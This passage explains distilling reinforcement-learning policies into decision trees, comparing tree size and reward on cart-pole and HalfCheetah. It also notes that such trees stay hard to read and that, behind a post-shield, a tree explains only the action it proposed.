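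The tree's size and performance depend on the task. For balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with three nodes did as well as the network. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 compared with 4,189). That tree was easier to analyse by computer than the network, but it still wasn't readable. Trees also need inputs such as position and speed, so a system that starts from camera images still needs another network to supply them.

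Behind a post-shield, even a deployed tree explains only the action it proposes, so a passenger would also need a record of any replacement.
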